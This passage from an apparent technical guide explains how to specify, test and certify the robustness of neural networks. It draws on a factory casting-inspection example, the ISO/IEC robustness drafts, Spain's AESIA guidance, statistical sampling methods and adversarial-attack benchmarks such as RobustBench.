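An engineer can check most of these bounds with a light meter or a ruler and create new test cases by changing one attribute of an existing case. For attributes that are not numbers, such as the casting model here or the words in a sentence, the description can list the permitted values.

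The table contains only what its author thought of. If castings often arrive with a film of oil, the bound "free of oil" excludes many of the castings the factory actually receives. A simple check is to take all the photographs from an ordinary week and count how many fall outside the bounds.

### Finding the perturbations

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), the draft on statistical methods, describes two ways to list the perturbations that a system should withstand. In the top-down approach, engineers break the domain into parts. For a self-driving car, they might divide the surroundings into weather, lighting and road conditions, and then ask what can change in each. For the casting inspector, the lighting could change because of an ageing lamp, a worker's shadow, or sunlight through a door. ISO/IEC recommend this approach at the start of a project,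 and ask engineers to describe and justify the type, variability and intensity of each perturbation.

Engineers working from the bottom up start with failures and look for what they have in common. They might find that most missed cracks occurred in the hour after someone wiped the lens, because the cloth left streaks. Few people would have predicted that without examining the failures, just as few would have guessed that one hospital's archive stored some of its X-rays with inverted colours.

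Records of failures are also incomplete, because a missed defect enters them only if somebody finds it later. Large cracks that make a pump leak will be over-represented, and small pores that nobody notices will be absent. The factory can fill this gap by having people re-inspect a random sample of the castings that the network passed. When a new perturbation turns up during development, ISO/IEC require the team to set and justify a threshold for it too.

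### Deciding what kind of claim it is

The domain in the table extends down to 300 lux, so a claim about 300 lux concerns in-domain robustness, and a failure there would mean that the network does not perform as promised. If the domain ended at 400 lux, the same photographs would test out-of-distribution robustness, and a failure would be a warning to users who might dim the lamp too far. For an out-of-distribution claim, ISO/IEC require the user to identify the other domain or define which circumstances count as atypical.

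The draft does not consistently distinguish the two kinds of claim. It discusses distribution shift under the heading of in-domain robustness, and it describes a performance drop as the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain results, although performance can also drop within the domain. Stating the two conditions being compared, here 600 and 300 lux, is therefore safer than relying on the labels.

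Part 2 also distinguishes local from global properties. A *local* property concerns changes to one given input. In an ISO/IEC example, a network correctly labels a photograph "car" and must still do so after a rotation of up to 5 degrees. This guarantee does not cover any other photograph. A *global* property holds for every possible input. Engineers can write one for an aircraft collision-avoidance system because each input has a meaning and a range of valid values. They can hardly do so for photographs, since nobody can specify in pixels which pictures show a casting.

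The casting claim concerns the share of defects detected among many castings, so strictly it is neither local nor global. Local results can still support it. If at most 30 of 1,000 defective castings tested change from detected to missed when the light dims, the share detected in that sample falls by at most 3 percentage points.

### Four kinds of expected behaviour

A claim must also state how the output should respond to a perturbation. ISO/IEC define four properties for this, each suited to different tasks.

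| Property | What it describes | Example | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same | The label "defective" does not change when the light dims | Classification and other decisions |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies | The estimated position of a casting moves by at most 0.5 mm when the light dims | Estimating a number |
| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most | The pixels on a crack count for more than those on the stamped mould number | Tasks that a person could also do |
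| Reachability | Which states a system can get into over many steps | A robot arm never enters the walkway | Controlling a machine or vehicle |

The question behind a stability claim can be closed, such as whether the label holds down to 300 lux, or open, such as how dim the light can get before the label changes. A closed question suits a contract, but the answer to an open one is more useful to an engineer choosing a lamp.

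The term "sensitivity" needs care because Part 2 appears to contain a mistake. It defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change, but a note says that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when the changes are informative. By the definition, it should be more likely to. The rest of the standard follows the definition, so users should too. The draft of Part 3 calls sensitivity an ability to keep outputs within a certain range, which would make more of it a good thing, and doctors use the word for the share of cases that a test detects. A claim should therefore give the largest permitted change, such as 0.5 mm, rather than "low sensitivity".

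AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide to robustness from Spain's AI supervisory agency, illustrates sensitivity with an insulin pump whose doses must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. The requirement is sensible, but a pump that gave every patient the same moderate dose would meet it, so a limit on the output has to come with a requirement that the output be right.

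Relevance helps to show that a network gets its answers for the right reasons, but experts can disagree about what those reasons are. Two networks may both be acceptable even if they rely on different parts of a picture. ISO/IEC therefore recommend agreeing beforehand on how to resolve disputes, for example by a vote.

Reachability applies to a network that steers a robot arm to remove castings, but not to one that only labels them. It requires a model of the surroundings, because the arm's next state depends on what it touches as well as on the network's output. If those surroundings are partly random, the claim has to give a probability.

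### Repairing the casting claim

The claim "robust to poor lighting" can now be made testable one part at a time, starting with the metric. Accuracy would be a bad choice because missed defects barely lower it when few castings are defective. The share of defects detected is better because it drops clearly when the network misses more of them.

The right metric depends on which errors do the most harm. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. Nearly every video the filter selects should be safe, even if it wrongly excludes some good ones. A shop may accept false alerts to catch most thieves. The casting inspector resembles the shoplifter detector, but its false alarms still need a limit, because a network could detect every defect at dusk by rejecting every casting.

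In a testable claim, "poor lighting" becomes a drop from the usual 600 lux to 300, measured at the casting. The exposure time has to stay fixed, because a camera that adjusts its exposure would offset some of the lost light. The claim should cover every light level in between, because a network that works at both ends of a range may still fail in the middle, as one of the bearing networks did at an intermediate speed.

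The claim also needs to state the starting detection rate. A network that falls from 95 to 91 per cent fails a 3-point limit, and one that falls from 80 to 78 passes, although a buyer would prefer the first. The limit should be in percentage points, and it helps to give the number of missed defects too. If the rate falls from 95 to 92 per cent, the network misses 8 defects in every hundred instead of 5, an increase of 60 per cent.

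An average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a fifth of the defective castings have cracks and the rest have pores. If the network does as well as ever on pores but loses 15 points on cracks, the overall drop is exactly 3 points. Since a crack is probably more dangerous than a pore, the limit should apply to each. The finished claim could read:

> Within the stated domain, version 2.3 of the network detects at least 95 per cent of castings with cracks and at least 95 per cent of castings with pores at 600 lux. At any level from 300 to 600 lux, each detection rate is at most 3 percentage points lower than at 600 lux, and the share of sound castings rejected is at most 2 points higher.

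The version number is needed because retraining the network, or even running it with less precise arithmetic on a cheaper chip, can change the result. The protocol should also state how certain the test must be, for instance by requiring the entire 95 per cent confidence interval for each drop to lie below the limit. The claim now has all the parts of Freiesleben and Grote's relational account, and a single set of photographs could prove the claim wrong.

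### Justifying the threshold

The draft of Part 3 requires a justification for a threshold such as three points but gives no method. One way to find a threshold is to work back from the cost of a miss. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 castings a year, of which 2,000 are defective, and the light is dim 5 per cent of the time. About 100 defective castings a year then pass the camera in dim light. If each miss costs €500 and the factory can accept €1,500 a year in extra losses, it can accept three extra misses a year, which raises the miss rate in dim light by 3 percentage points.

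The result is only as accurate as the estimates. If a miss actually costs €1,000, the threshold should be 1.5 points. The calculation can also show that a new lamp would cost less than the losses, in which case there is no need to keep arguing about the network. It is unsuitable for a part whose failure could injure someone, because few people would want to set that threshold by price. Tamponi and colleagues likewise argue that the tolerance should be lower where the risk is higher, as in clinical decisions.

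Human performance can also serve as the standard. If the factory's inspectors find 88 per cent of the same defects at 300 lux, a network whose detection rate falls from 95 to 90 per cent at that light level is still better than they are. This supports a minimum detection rate of 88 per cent in dim light, but not a limit on the drop. Anyone making this comparison should test the inspectors in dim light too, because people also see less well in it.

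A factory that already has a camera system can require the new network to lose no more performance than the old system. This requirement is easy to explain to managers and to measure on the same castings. However, an operator may have been helping the old system by turning up the lamp or rechecking doubtful parts. If so, the comparison should include the operator. If the old system was poor, the new network could meet the requirement and still be poor.

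Whatever the method, the team has to set the threshold before the test. Suppose it measures a drop of 3.8 points and then decides that 4 is acceptable. It would presumably have chosen 5 if the drop had been 4.8, so the network could not have failed, and passing is no evidence of robustness. The measured drop is still useful to a buyer with their own threshold, but the team should report it only as a measurement, without saying that the network passed.

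Repeated testing can make a threshold unreliable even if the team set it in advance. Suppose a network isn't robust enough to meet the threshold, but has a one in ten chance of passing a small test by luck. If the team tests it five times on new samples, making changes between tests that don't help, it has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once. Reusing the same photographs doesn't solve this, because the team will gradually fit the network to them. A reader should therefore ask how many tests the network failed before it passed.

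### The Spanish guide

The robustness guide quoted above is one of 16 that Spain published in December 2025 to help providers prepare for the AI Act. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), the guides were developed from a regulatory sandbox in which the organisers advised Spanish companies on twelve high-risk systems. They are not binding, but in June 2026 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) still presented them as a practical reference until the European standards are approved.

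Readers should check which revision they have. AESIA promised to update the guide once the Digital Omnibus was approved, and that law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). The revision of 10 December 2025 names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness, but robustness is now the subject of Part 5.

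The guide's main example is a system that detects false police reports. According to its risk analysis, a stray keyword could change the result, and the worst error is to dismiss a genuine report as false. To test for this, the provider selects equal numbers of genuine and false reports and randomly changes 5 per cent of the words in each, or ten words in a 200-word report, using a broad Spanish vocabulary. The provider then studies how the system responds.

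This claim is a good start but unfinished, because AESIA sets no limit on how many results may change. The perturbation is also doubtful. Victims do not swap words at random, and a random swap can replace "knife" with "spoon", which may change the correct answer. Spelling mistakes would be more realistic. ISO/IEC describe one test in which the tester swaps neighbouring letters and checks whether the output changes. A better claim might be that, among genuine reports that the system classifies correctly, at most one in a hundred becomes "false" when 5 per cent of the words contain such a mistake. The guide calls this property sensitivity, but under Part 2 stability is the better name because the output is a label.

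A perturbation can also be missing data, as in the guide's second example, a system that ranks employees for promotion. Some employees have incomplete records, and the system might rank them lower for that reason alone. The provider therefore has the system alert staff to incomplete records and produce an alternative ranking with estimates for the missing data. A robustness claim for this system could set a maximum number of places an employee may drop when part of a complete record is deleted.

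AESIA expects the technical documentation to explain how to obtain and interpret the robustness metrics, and to give the permitted ranges of inputs, outputs and adjustable settings. It should also state the minimum acceptable value of each metric. If the provider cannot guarantee these values, there must be a way to notify a human operator or shut the system down. The provider must update the documentation after every relevant change to the model or its surroundings, and must disclose known trade-offs, such as between robustness and privacy.

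Less helpfully, the section on certifying robustness recommends ethical software licences such as the Hippocratic License. These restrict what people may do with software, so signing one is no evidence that a network is robust to conditions such as dim light.

### Two similar tasks with different claims

Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical studies to show how much a robustness claim depends on the situation. In both, researchers trained the same broad type of neural network on medical images and measured AUROC before and after a change, but one group tested deliberate attacks and the other tested a move to a different country.

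Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained networks to distinguish three types of kidney cancer in images of tissue. One network had an AUROC of 96.0 per cent on normal images from a hospital in Aachen. The researchers then altered the images to mislead it, at three strengths that were all far too weak for people to see, and its AUROC fell to 91.9, 74.9 and 42.9 per cent. A claim that this network resists attacks is therefore meaningless unless it states the strength of the attack. A vision transformer, another type of network, had an AUROC of 95.8 per cent on the normal images and 82.7 per cent under the strongest of the three attacks.

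Sathitratanacheewin, Sunanta and Pongpirul (2020), in *Deep learning for automated classification of tuberculosis-related chest X-Ray*, trained a tuberculosis-detection network on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on other X-rays from Shenzhen and on American ones. According to the review *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays*, AUROC was 85 per cent on the Shenzhen images and 70 per cent on the American ones. The Chinese images showed confirmed tuberculosis, whereas the American labels recorded features associated with it, so some of the drop may come from the difference in labels. A robustness claim about moving a network between hospitals should therefore specify how the correct label is determined at each one.

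Tamponi and colleagues say the tests differ because manipulation is a plausible risk in digital pathology, while the X-ray network has to work on new populations. That is only part of the explanation, because the researchers also chose what to study. Someone could tamper with X-rays too, and tissue images vary between laboratories. The kidney network had already moved to a new hospital before the attacks began, since its training images came from an American collection. The comparison shows that neither result can substitute for the other, so a hospital that buys either system may well need both claims, each with its own threshold.

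### Common faults

Developers often choose perturbations because they are easy to produce. Adding random noise to a photograph or darkening every pixel takes one line of code, while testing the effect of oil requires photographing oily castings. Darkening a picture in software also does not reproduce the effect of dimming the lamp, because a real camera produces relatively more noise in low light. A reader can spot tests chosen for convenience by checking which test varies each attribute in the description of the domain. If the tests cover five kinds of digital noise and nothing that happens to the castings, the developer probably chose them for what the software could easily produce, without considering conditions in the factory.

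Robustness claims also often leave out combinations of perturbations. Suppose the network loses 2 points in dim light and 2 points when a casting is slightly turned. Each loss is within the limit of 3, but together they may come to 4 points or more. Testing every combination is impractical, since six perturbations already make 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. Perturbations that share a cause are a sensible place to start. For example, if a technician compensates for a weak lamp with a longer exposure, castings that move on a belt will also blur.

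The hardest fault for an outsider to spot is a domain that the developer has narrowed until the network passes. Each exclusion may sound reasonable, such as leaving some early sepsis cases out of the test of the second Epic model. The buyer can check the stated domain against a log of real conditions. If the claim covers only light above 400 lux, and the hall is dimmer than that for 12 per cent of working hours, the claim does not apply for about an hour of every eight-hour shift.

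## Measuring robustness with test data

The most direct way to check the casting claim is to photograph defective castings in normal and dim light and count how many the network detects each time. This is a statistical method. According to the overview by ISO (2021), such methods give reproducible results on specified data, which field trials and expert judgement may not. The counting is easy, but someone has to choose what to count, and two measures can give opposite verdicts on the same photographs. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describe five:

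| Measure | What the tester obtains | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference between performance in normal and changed conditions | Robust if the drop is below the threshold |
| Pass-or-fail test | The share of cases that fail under a known perturbation | Robust if the share is below the threshold |
| Violation probability | The estimated chance that a random perturbation breaks a required property | Robust if the chance is below a critical probability |
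| Separability | The estimated size of the smallest change that alters the output | Only for comparing networks |
| Curvature | How simple a shape the network's outputs form | Only for comparing networks |

None of these rules requires an allowance for sampling error, the difference between the result on the castings tested and the result on all the castings the factory will make.

### Three kinds of test data

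A *common dataset* is a single collection that represents the domain of use. The tester changes each item automatically, for example by adding noise, and compares the network's outputs before and after. If the label should stay the same, the tester doesn't need to know the right label and can use a million unlabelled photographs. This takes little work, but it works only for changes that software can imitate well.

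*Paired data* contain two versions of each case that differ only in the perturbation, such as photographs of the same casting in the same position at 600 and 300 lux. Any peculiarity of the casting affects both photographs. Pairs suit any condition that the tester can switch on and off.

With *two separate sets*, one contains cases from normal conditions and the other contains different cases from changed conditions. The sets may differ in size and source. Sometimes there is no alternative, because the same casting can't be made in both a new mould and a worn one. ISO/IEC require the perturbation to be the main difference between the sets, which is hard to ensure. In the pneumonia study, for instance, the hospitals also differed in what they counted as pneumonia.

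With every kind of data, the normal cases have to represent the domain of use, and the test cases should be independent of the training data. A new photograph of a casting that already appears in the training data is a poor test case, because the casting itself is not new. The defective castings should also come from an inspection that did not involve the network. If the factory collects only the parts that the network flagged, the network will appear to detect every defect.

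### The casting test

Suppose the factory photographs 1,000 defective castings in both lights. The network detects 970 in normal light and 945 in dim light.

| | Detected in dim light | Missed in dim light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected in normal light | 935 | 35 | 970 |
| Missed in normal light | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |

The network loses 35 detections and gains 10, so the detection rate drops by 25 in 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points. Another 1,000 castings would give a slightly different figure. For paired data, the standard error of the drop depends only on the castings whose result changed:

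√(35 + 10 − 25²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0067, or 0.67 points.

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 1.2 to 3.8 points.

The threshold in the casting claim was 3 points. The network passes under the draft's rule, because 2.5 is less than 3. It fails under the protocol in the previous section, which required the whole interval to lie below the limit, because the interval extends to 3.8. This failure means only that the factory has not shown the drop to be small enough, and the true drop may well be under 3 points.

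The stricter rule protects the buyer. A network with a true drop of 3.5 points would have about a one in five chance of showing a drop below 3 points in a test of this size, and it would then pass as robust under the draft's rule. When the sample is small, the stricter rule also rejects many good networks, and a supplier could object to that. If the drop and the share of changed results stayed the same, the factory would need about 6,800 defective castings to bring the upper end of the interval down to 3 points, which would take more than three years at 2,000 defective castings a year. The supplier could shorten this by pooling castings from several customers, or the two sides could agree in advance to accept a less certain result.

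The claim also set a separate limit for cracks. If 200 of the 1,000 castings have cracks, and their results change at the same rates, the interval for cracks extends 2.9 points to each side. With a measured drop of 2.5 points, the true drop could then be anything from zero to more than 5 points.

Pairing made the test considerably more precise. If the factory had photographed 1,000 castings in normal light and a different 1,000 in dim light, and found the same detection rates as in the paired test, the interval would have run from 0.7 to 4.3 points. Matching the paired test's precision would have taken about 1,830 castings under each light.

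### Counting failures one by one

The same photographs can be used for a pass-or-fail test in which each pair is one case. If the requirement is stability, the network fails on 45 of 1,000 castings, or 4.5 per cent. If only lost detections count, it fails on 35 of the 970 that it detected at first, or 3.6 per cent. Both rates exceed a threshold of 3 per cent, so the network fails the test either way, although its performance drop of 2.5 points was within a limit of 3 points. If a contract gives only the number 3, the parties could therefore dispute whether the network met the requirement.

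ISO/IEC suggest measuring the drop in performance mainly for out-of-distribution robustness. They suggest pass-or-fail tests mainly for in-domain robustness, when people understand a perturbation well enough to model it. Their examples come from CheckList, a method for testing language software. One test adds a random web address to the end of a social media post and checks that the output stays the same. Another adds a friendly phrase to a review and checks that the software does not become less confident that the review is positive. These tests locate a fault more precisely than an overall score.

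### How many tests a rare failure needs

Some requirements concern failures so rare that an ordinary test will probably not contain any. Suppose a network must fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests would be 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent at *n* = 29,956, so the tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to reach 95 per cent confidence. A tester who decides in advance to allow one failure needs about 47,000 tests for the same confidence.

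The tests have to be independent. Thirty photographs of each of 1,000 castings do not amount to 30,000 independent tests, because a network that misses a crack in one photograph of a casting will probably miss it in the others.

The choice of formula can affect the number of tests even more than the requirement does. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems for regulators with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its true value. The inequality is safe but very cautious, and the paper acknowledges that developers may have to abandon models that are good enough. For a failure rate limit of 1 in 10,000, it would require about 150 million tests without a failure, whereas the exact calculation requires 30,000. Both methods leave a chance, here 5 per cent, that a network at the limit passes by luck. The paper argues that regulators and the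 law have to allow for that chance explicitly.

### Sampling rare failures

When a computer can generate the perturbations, testers can find rare failures without waiting for them. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted a technique called multi-level splitting, which treats an unlikely event as a series of more likely ones.

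Suppose an engineer wants to know how often random sensor noise makes the network label one particular cracked casting "sound". The program makes 10,000 noisy versions of the photograph and scores each by how close the network comes to the wrong label. It keeps the tenth with the highest scores, copies them until there are 10,000 again, and alters each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the lowest score among those it kept. Then it repeats these steps with the new versions. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth. If 40 per cent of the versions produce the wrong label after six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million.

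Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already established that the network could violate exactly 172 of 500 required properties. Plain sampling with 10 billion random inputs missed 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned the idea into a pass-or-fail test. The user sets a critical probability and the accepted risk of a false pass, and the program calculates how many rounds it needs. It uses as few as two noisy versions of the photograph, and in each round it replaces the one furthest from an error. If neither has produced an error by the end of the last round, the network passes for that photograph. With two versions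 and a 1 per cent risk of a false pass, a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰ takes 64 rounds and one of 10⁻³⁰ takes 167, because the number of rounds grows only logarithmically as the critical probability falls. On ResNet-50, a large image network, checking a level of 10⁻¹⁵ took about 1,200 to 1,500 runs of the network per photograph, whereas plain sampling would need about 3 million billion.

The method can still pass a network that it should fail. Of 225 cases from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, it passed nine that a formal method had rejected, even with a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Tit and colleagues explain that the violations were rarer than that threshold. The random alterations may also have missed the small region where the errors were. The guarantee holds only if each round explores thoroughly enough. The method also reached a verdict on six cases that the formal method had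 left undecided.

Later work has tried to make such estimates faster and more reliable. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses information from inside the network to find failures with fewer runs. Mu and Lim warn in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) that approximate estimates can miss critical failures and make a network look more robust than it is. They use exact statistical tests instead.

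Rare-event sampling reduces how many times the computer has to run the network, but not how many castings a factory has to collect. A probability of 10⁻¹⁵ applies to simulated noise on one photograph. In the ResNet-50 experiment, 19 of the 100 photographs failed at the weakest noise level and 41 at the strongest. To estimate a failure rate across all castings, the factory would need either 30,000 real castings or a simulator that it has shown to produce realistic cracks.

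### Distance and curvature

A probability is less useful against an attacker, who will look for the one change that works, however rare it is. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and say the distance to the nearest error may then matter more. Separability measures are meant to estimate that distance. In ISO/IEC's example, the program samples how quickly the output changes around an input, uses extreme value statistics to estimate the fastest possible change, and from that calculates the smallest perturbation that could alter the decision.

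The result is meant to be a lower bound on the size of change that can make an attack succeed. Webb and colleagues report that a closely related estimate was often too high, because attacks succeeded with smaller changes. A factory that treated such an estimate as a guarantee would be misled.

Curvature analysis assumes that realistic photographs form a surface within the much larger space of all possible pixel combinations. The network maps this surface to a second one made of its outputs. If the second surface is simple and flat, small changes to a photograph should have little effect on the output.

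ISO/IEC recommend both measures only for comparing networks. This is sensible but not enough, because a network that labels every casting "sound" would score best on either measure. The tester first has to check that the networks detect defects about equally well.

### Confidence and cross-validation are weak evidence

The draft also mentions Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the possible labels. With two labels, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99 to 1 split has 0.08 bits. ISO/IEC write that low entropy across all predictions suggests more robustness. But low entropy shows only that the network is confident. If dim light hides a crack, the network may be 99 per cent sure that the casting is sound, and the entropy will be as low as for an equally confident correct answer.

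Monte Carlo dropout has a similar weakness. The tester runs the same photograph through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of its elements each time, and checks how much the answers vary. The answers can agree and still all be wrong, particularly if the training data contained no dim photographs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that even a prediction with a mathematical certificate can be wrong, since the usual definition only requires the prediction to be stable. Researchers therefore usually count only the stable predictions that are also correct.

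Entropy is more useful for flagging predictions that may be wrong. If a test shows that most errors in dim light come with high entropy, the factory can send castings with high-entropy predictions to a human inspector. The test requires labelled photographs, which the factory can also use to measure the detection rate.

In cross-validation, the developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains the network on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Similar scores suggest that the result doesn't depend on which photographs were in the training data. But if all the photographs were taken under one lamp in March, the scores don't show how the network would perform in other conditions. ISO/IEC call the method "only a rough estimation" of how well performance will hold up. They also suggest bootstrap resampling, which retrains the network on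 random selections from the original data and has the same limit.

Cross-validation is much more informative when developers split the data by the condition that will change, so that each part comes from a single lamp, mould or factory. The gearbox and bearing studies described earlier did this.

Retraining also introduces chance, because developers start from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that the share of inputs with provably stable labels varied much more between seeds than accuracy did, and by more than most published improvements. Seeds that did unusually well sometimes lost their advantage on a second test set. A supplier who trains twenty networks and delivers the best one should therefore test it again on new data.

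### What tests on changed data have found

In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a version of a large photograph collection with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and snow, each at five strengths. Newer networks made fewer errors on the corrupted photographs, but mostly because they made fewer errors in general, and the extra errors caused by corruption had hardly declined over several years. Such results depend on the list of corruptions, as *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues. If a benchmark includes several kinds of noise with similar effects on networks, a network that handles noise well gets credit for it several times, and the benchmark may still leave out other corruptions.

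Also in 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Networks scored 11 to 14 points lower on them, although the photographs had not been corrupted. The networks kept roughly the same order, so the old test had ranked them about right. A year later Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had selected the photographs. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The case matters to anyone comparing two separate sets, because even careful people can create a difference between them without noticing.

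*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training networks to be robust, using 229 networks, including recent transformer types, and seven image collections. Some networks had been trained on adversarial examples (*adversarial training*) and others on random perturbations. Adversarial training usually made networks more robust to both attacks and random perturbations, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. Training on random perturbations preserved more accuracy but gave less protection against attacks. A hybrid method combined many of the advantages of both, but training took longer.

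Robustness to one perturbation may not carry over to a stronger one of the same kind. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit-recognition network as it was trained to resist small perturbations. Its robustness to perturbations three times as large started to decline after about 20 passes through the data, which tests using only the small perturbations would not have shown.

Language models are neural networks, and testers can perturb their input by rewording it. In 2025 Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces or more dramatic language. The four models they tested became 7 to 9 per cent more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. Because of this lack of stability, a nervous patient or a poor typist may get worse advice.

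In the same year, Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 68 multiple-choice questions from a medical benchmark and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". Every model did worse. Llama 3.3 lost 38 percentage points, and DeepSeek-R1, which its developer had trained to reason step by step, lost 9. A model that recognises familiar answers without working them out would score lower on the changed questions, but the new format may also be harder. Giving both versions to doctors would help separate the two explanations. With 68 questions, each question is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

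Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The tests are easy to repeat, and a hospital should run them on the version it intends to use and again after an update.

### Why weak attacks flatter a network

To measure resistance to attack, ISO/IEC suggest setting a maximum perturbation and counting how many inputs the network then gets wrong. The tester has to search for harmful perturbations, and a poor search finds fewer of them, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true accuracy. One method in the draft, the fast gradient sign method, calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the error and takes a single step in that direction. Another, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each. The draft accepts either, so a supplier could comply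 with it using the weaker single-step attack and report a higher accuracy.

In a small demonstration in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), one network classified 46 of 50 pictures correctly before any attack. Projected gradient descent left it with 29 correct (58 per cent), and two stronger attacks left it with 26 (52 per cent). The paper's leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *RobustBench* reports that, in an earlier large study, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original publications reported in almost every case.

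Some defences make harmful perturbations harder to find without removing them, for example by giving the attacker no useful gradient or by adding randomness that confuses the calculation. The leaderboard generally excludes such defences, and it invites researchers to design attacks for particular networks. These attacks have lowered several scores, including one that fell from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent. Another fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when researchers reused adversarial examples they had made for the network on which the defence was built.

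The best-known list on RobustBench uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The top network correctly classifies 93.68 per cent of normal pictures and 73.71 per cent under attack. An ordinary network on the list scores 94.78 per cent on normal pictures and zero under attack. The 2018 network that made adversarial training popular scores 44.04 per cent under attack, so defences have improved a great deal, but the top network still gets more than a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack. On a similar collection with 100 categories, the leading network scores 75.22 per cent on normal pictures and 42.66 per cent under attack.

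Progress on the ten-category list seems to have slowed. None of its entries is newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the same network first. Rankings can also depend on which attack was used. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks a different network, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28 per cent. RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10 per cent.

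A high place on the list does not show that a network can cope with bad weather. In another demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified about 74 per cent of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22 and 39 per cent. Adversarial training helps on average across many corruptions, but a car maker would need to know that fog is an exception.

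### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether a network has to give up accuracy to become robust. Those who think it does argue that a network can resist attacks only by ignoring patterns that are fragile but useful, such as a faint texture that helps tell a cat from a dog. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* argues that there is such a trade-off between telling categories apart and resisting attacks.

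Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were less accurate on normal pictures by 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, depending on the collection and the kind of attack. Only two were more accurate than their counterparts, by 0.4 points each. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one, but the exact matches alone gave a similar range, from 4 to 14 points.

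Robust training appears to reduce accuracy by very different amounts, depending on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The top network on the leaderboard is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one listed there, but almost 6 points less accurate than the best ordinary network Bunzel found for the same pictures, which reaches 99.5 per cent. A buyer should ask how accurate the same design is without the robust training.

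These figures describe existing networks and do not prove that robust networks must be less accurate on normal pictures. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distances between pictures of different categories in several common collections. The pictures were much further apart than the usual attacks could move them, so a network that is both accurate and robust is possible in principle. The difficulty would then be in how people train networks. Some of the leaderboard's entries combine an ordinary network with a robust one, and two of these correctly classify more than 95 per cent of normal pictures and 68 to 70 per cent of pictures under attack.

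*Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes a training method meant to reconcile accuracy on normal pictures with accuracy under attack, and compares it with other methods by averaging the two. The average is convenient, but it treats both as equally important. A network scoring 90 and 40 has the same average as one scoring 75 and 55, though most buyers would prefer one to the other.

The evidence that robustness reduces accuracy is strong for current defences against attacks and weaker for robustness to ordinary changes such as dim light. For those changes, training on random perturbations preserved more accuracy in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The casting factory can work out how much loss of accuracy it could accept. Of its 2,000 defective castings a year, about 1,900 are inspected in normal light and 100 in dim light. A training method that removed the whole 2.5-point drop in dim light would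 catch two or three more defective castings a year. If the same method lowered accuracy in normal light by 3.5 points, the smallest average loss that Bunzel found, the factory would miss about 66 more. The same 3.5-point loss might be worth accepting for a face-recognition gate that people have a reason to fool.

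## Proving robustness with formal methods

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Suppose each pixel in a 100 by 100 pixel photograph of a casting may become up to two brightness levels lighter or darker. That allows 5 to the power of 10,000 different pictures, a number with 6,990 digits, which is too many to test individually. A formal method analyses the whole set at once. According to ISO/IEC, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving this requires formal analysis. The drawback is that the set usually covers only small changes to an input. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describe formal methods as suited to local changes and statistical methods as a way to explore conditions more widely.

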